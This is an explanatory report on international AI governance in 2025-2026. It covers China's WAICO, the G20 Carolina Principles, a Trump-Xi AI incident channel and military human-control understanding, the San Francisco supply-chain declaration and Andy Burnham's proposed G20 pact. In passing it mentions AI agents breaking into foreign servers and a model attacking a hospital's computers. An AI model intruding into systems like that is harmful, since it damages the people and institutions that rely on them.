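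China has called for international governance of AI more consistently than the United States has. In October 2023, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China supported UN discussions on creating an international institution for AI. The initiative called for a bigger voice for developing countries, respect for each country's sovereignty, and testing based on a system's level of risk. It opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development.

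The UN suits China for several reasons. Developing countries, many of which have good relations with Beijing, hold a majority in the General Assembly. China has a veto in the Security Council. And in 2023 the main alternatives were the G7, which doesn't include China, and a series of summits that Britain had started.

China has since set up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi promoted it at the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea, saying it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement. António Guterres attended the ceremony, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

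WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, which are broad goals that don't amount to an inspection regime. The next day Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, and promised cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also objected, without naming the country he meant, to stretching the concept of national security and to putting one country's security above that of others.

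Chinese leaders do talk about safety. Xi has said that AI should always be under human control, and has called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. The Call for Control asks for similar measures, but China had not signed it. China's leaders may have disliked a text that others wrote, or may not have wanted to accept limits that the United States rejected. WAICO lets China lead on governance without first saying whether it would let foreigners inspect a Chinese data centre.

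### Middle powers and developing countries

Governments caught between the United States and China have tried to keep several options open. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the Shenzhen summit that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop international frameworks. Canada had signalled before Chapel Hill that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. At Chapel Hill, the EU's Virkkunen also supported innovation but insisted on close international coordination. Canada and the EU then both endorsed the American text.

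Kazakhstan went furthest toward joining every initiative. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership when the country helped found WAICO in July, and he signed the Call for Control two months later. Joining both makes sense for a country that has no frontier lab and doesn't know which forum will matter. Joining has required almost nothing so far, and staying out might mean having no say later.

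Developing countries have mostly wanted a share in AI and in decisions about it. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, governments including South Africa, Brazil and India pressed for AI that serves development, supported by data governance and digital infrastructure. A G20 task force that year also stressed global AI governance that would let developing countries participate meaningfully. The United States didn't attend the summit and declined to join its declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

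India hosted the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and has to deal with both camps. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* predicted that India would side with the United States on growth and technology while arguing firmly for developing countries' priorities. South Africa, which had just chaired the G20's most ambitious discussion of AI and development, had less choice. When the United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025, it announced that it wouldn't invite South Africa's government to any meetings, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*.

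### The G20's Carolina Principles

Governments still agreed on a few things in the autumn of 2026. On 2 September, ministers at Chapel Hill endorsed the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), non-binding guidelines for AI and other new technologies. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that all the G20 nations, including China and Russia, supported it after an "enormous amount of work". But its opening words refer only to the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", and South Africa, which had been excluded, was presumably not among them.

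The ministers agreed to:

- apply existing rules for sectors such as medicine or finance to new technologies, where appropriate;
- write new rules only for problems that existing law can't adequately deal with;
- consider the cost of adopting a technology late or not at all;
- develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", while allowing international discussions;
- promote voluntary cooperation between countries.

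Eastland and InfoCom both reported that the principles call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies. The text favors this but doesn't rule out a new national or international body, so the Americans didn't get quite what they had asked for. A government that wants an AI agency could argue that agents breaking into foreign servers are a new kind of problem that existing law doesn't cover, while one that doesn't want an agency could quote the line about sovereignty.

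In their longer statement, the G20 (2026) ministers affirmed that consumers would determine "through free market competition" which AI models best meet their needs. That is a sensible way to choose a writing assistant, but it doesn't help a hospital whose computers are attacked by a model that somebody else chose.

The same group had sounded quite different under South Africa's presidency a year earlier, though most of its members hadn't changed. The host drafts the text and chooses the agenda, and the others usually prefer a weak document to a public dispute. So the unanimity at Chapel Hill is poor evidence that Canada, Brazil or Germany had adopted the American view. Germany's chancellor signed the Call for Control 19 days later.

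### Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, the two governments announced after a three-day summit in Washington (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The idea is that if, for example, a Chinese power company discovers an American AI agent in its systems, Beijing can ask Washington whether it is an accident before assuming it is an attack.

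In mid-November the channel still wasn't operating. People briefed on the summit preparations told Reuters that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials (VOA, 2026). Bessent planned to use the Shenzhen talks to work out how the two countries would warn each other and share methods of testing advanced systems.

A seven-week delay is not shocking, given that the United States and the Soviet Union took about ten weeks to get their hotline working in 1963 after signing a detailed agreement on it. But they had to install telegraph equipment, whereas the difficult questions in 2026 were presumably what counts as an incident and how much each side has to reveal. AI agents that can break into a server in a few hours could also do so before senior officials work out how to reach each other.

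The two presidents met again on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements.

The Chinese account was more general than Bessent's. According to the state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported both accounts, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) attributed nearly the same words to Xi. The accounts don't contradict each other, since keeping AI under human control would include military AI, but the Chinese wording doesn't confirm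 that Xi promised anything specific about launching operations.

In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China's official summary echoed the American one, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. That agreement was narrower, but it is easier to hold a government to something it has said itself.

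Bessent's version also leaves important terms undefined. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, a much smaller category. He didn't say whether a ship's defences could fire at an incoming missile without human approval when there is no time to get it, or whether a person who approves an AI's recommendation after reading it for three seconds counts as involved.

Even the technology's name remains a small point of difference. The White House said in September that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". In November, the Chinese accounts still used the term "AI".

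The two governments found they could agree on the incident channel and the military understanding without giving up the race. Unlike the wider proposals, these measures would not slow a lab down or expose a company's secrets, and the two countries don't need to trust each other very much to benefit from fewer misunderstandings.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Four days before Trump met Xi, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to protect the supply chains that AI depends on. The partners were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

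All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that began in December 2025 to make technology supply chains more secure. In San Francisco they agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks the industry uses. They also called for coordinated action against economic coercion and "non-market policies", a phrase American officials often use about China.

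Three of the signatories, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had also signed the Call for Control, but India, Japan and Britain had not. States apparently found it easier to agree on keeping technology away from outsiders than on limiting what members do with it. This is unsurprising, because each member of a supply chain pact expects to gain from it, and most of the burden falls on countries outside it.

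When reporters asked about the declaration, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groups. The State Department had said at Pax Silica's launch that the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country. China's objection is partly self-interested, but a group that controls chips and excludes China gives Beijing a reason to build its own supply chain. If China succeeds, the parties to a future treaty could no longer track most of the world's chips through a few factories.

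The declaration could also help a global framework. Countries that already cooperate against smuggling would have some of the chip records that inspectors need. They could later sell chips only to buyers who accept safety rules, though they haven't proposed this. The two most important suppliers, Taiwan and the Netherlands, are not on the list, and a new measure to limit China's access to chips has met opposition in the Netherlands, according to The National.

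### Burnham's pact

Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree on a "pact" on AI at their summit in Manchester in November 2027, after Britain takes over the group's presidency from the United States. According to a Politico analysis that Enikos relayed, he wants to follow the example of Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the group, who used it to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis.

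At the end of November 2026, Burnham gave Parliament four principles for the pact: human control of AI, transparency about the labs' new discoveries, independent verification of how developers manage risks, and making the most of AI's benefits. His team had reportedly put them together the weekend before. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a cross-party group on AI, thought they needed a great deal of work.

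Some people in the British government favour two stages. Countries would start with technical standards, many of them already in development, that the AI companies could largely supervise themselves. A formal global agreement on regulation would come later, and would probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both. The first stage seems achievable, partly because it requires so little. But without the independent verification in Burnham's third principle, it would repeat the main weakness of the voluntary commitments.

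A senior figure familiar with the plans described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing", which suggests going ahead without unwilling countries. But Burnham also needs American and Chinese approval for a pact that covers the G20. Waiting for Washington and Beijing would let them weaken the text to something like the Carolina Principles, while going ahead without them may produce another version of the Call for Control, which he declined to sign in September because he wanted to be an honest broker.

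Britain's claim to neutrality has also been harder to make since San Francisco. Britain has joined a security agreement with the United States that China regards as part of an exclusive club. Chinese officials may still talk to Burnham, since they also talk to Trump, but they have little reason to see him as neutral. One Labour MP complained that neither the Chinese nor the US government knew what Britain wanted from the G20.

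Brown had an advantage that Burnham lacks. By 2009, the financial crisis had hurt nearly every G20 country, and the American government also wanted stricter rules. The AI incidents of 2026 frightened people but caused far less damage. A large cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November did change Burnham's view of the urgency, according to one of Politico's sources. Trump had even more warning, from incidents involving American companies, and still opposed global regulation.

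Burnham told MPs that November 2027, the month of his own summit, "would be too late" to agree on safeguards. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, expected officials to settle the outline of any deal at meetings in December or January and then in March, so a willing group could in principle start on parts of it before the summit.

The American presidency's last big event is the leaders' summit at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December 2026, where leaders are due to adopt the Carolina Principles. British officials expected no separate session on AI, with the war in Ukraine likely to dominate. They planned to raise Burnham's four principles in private.
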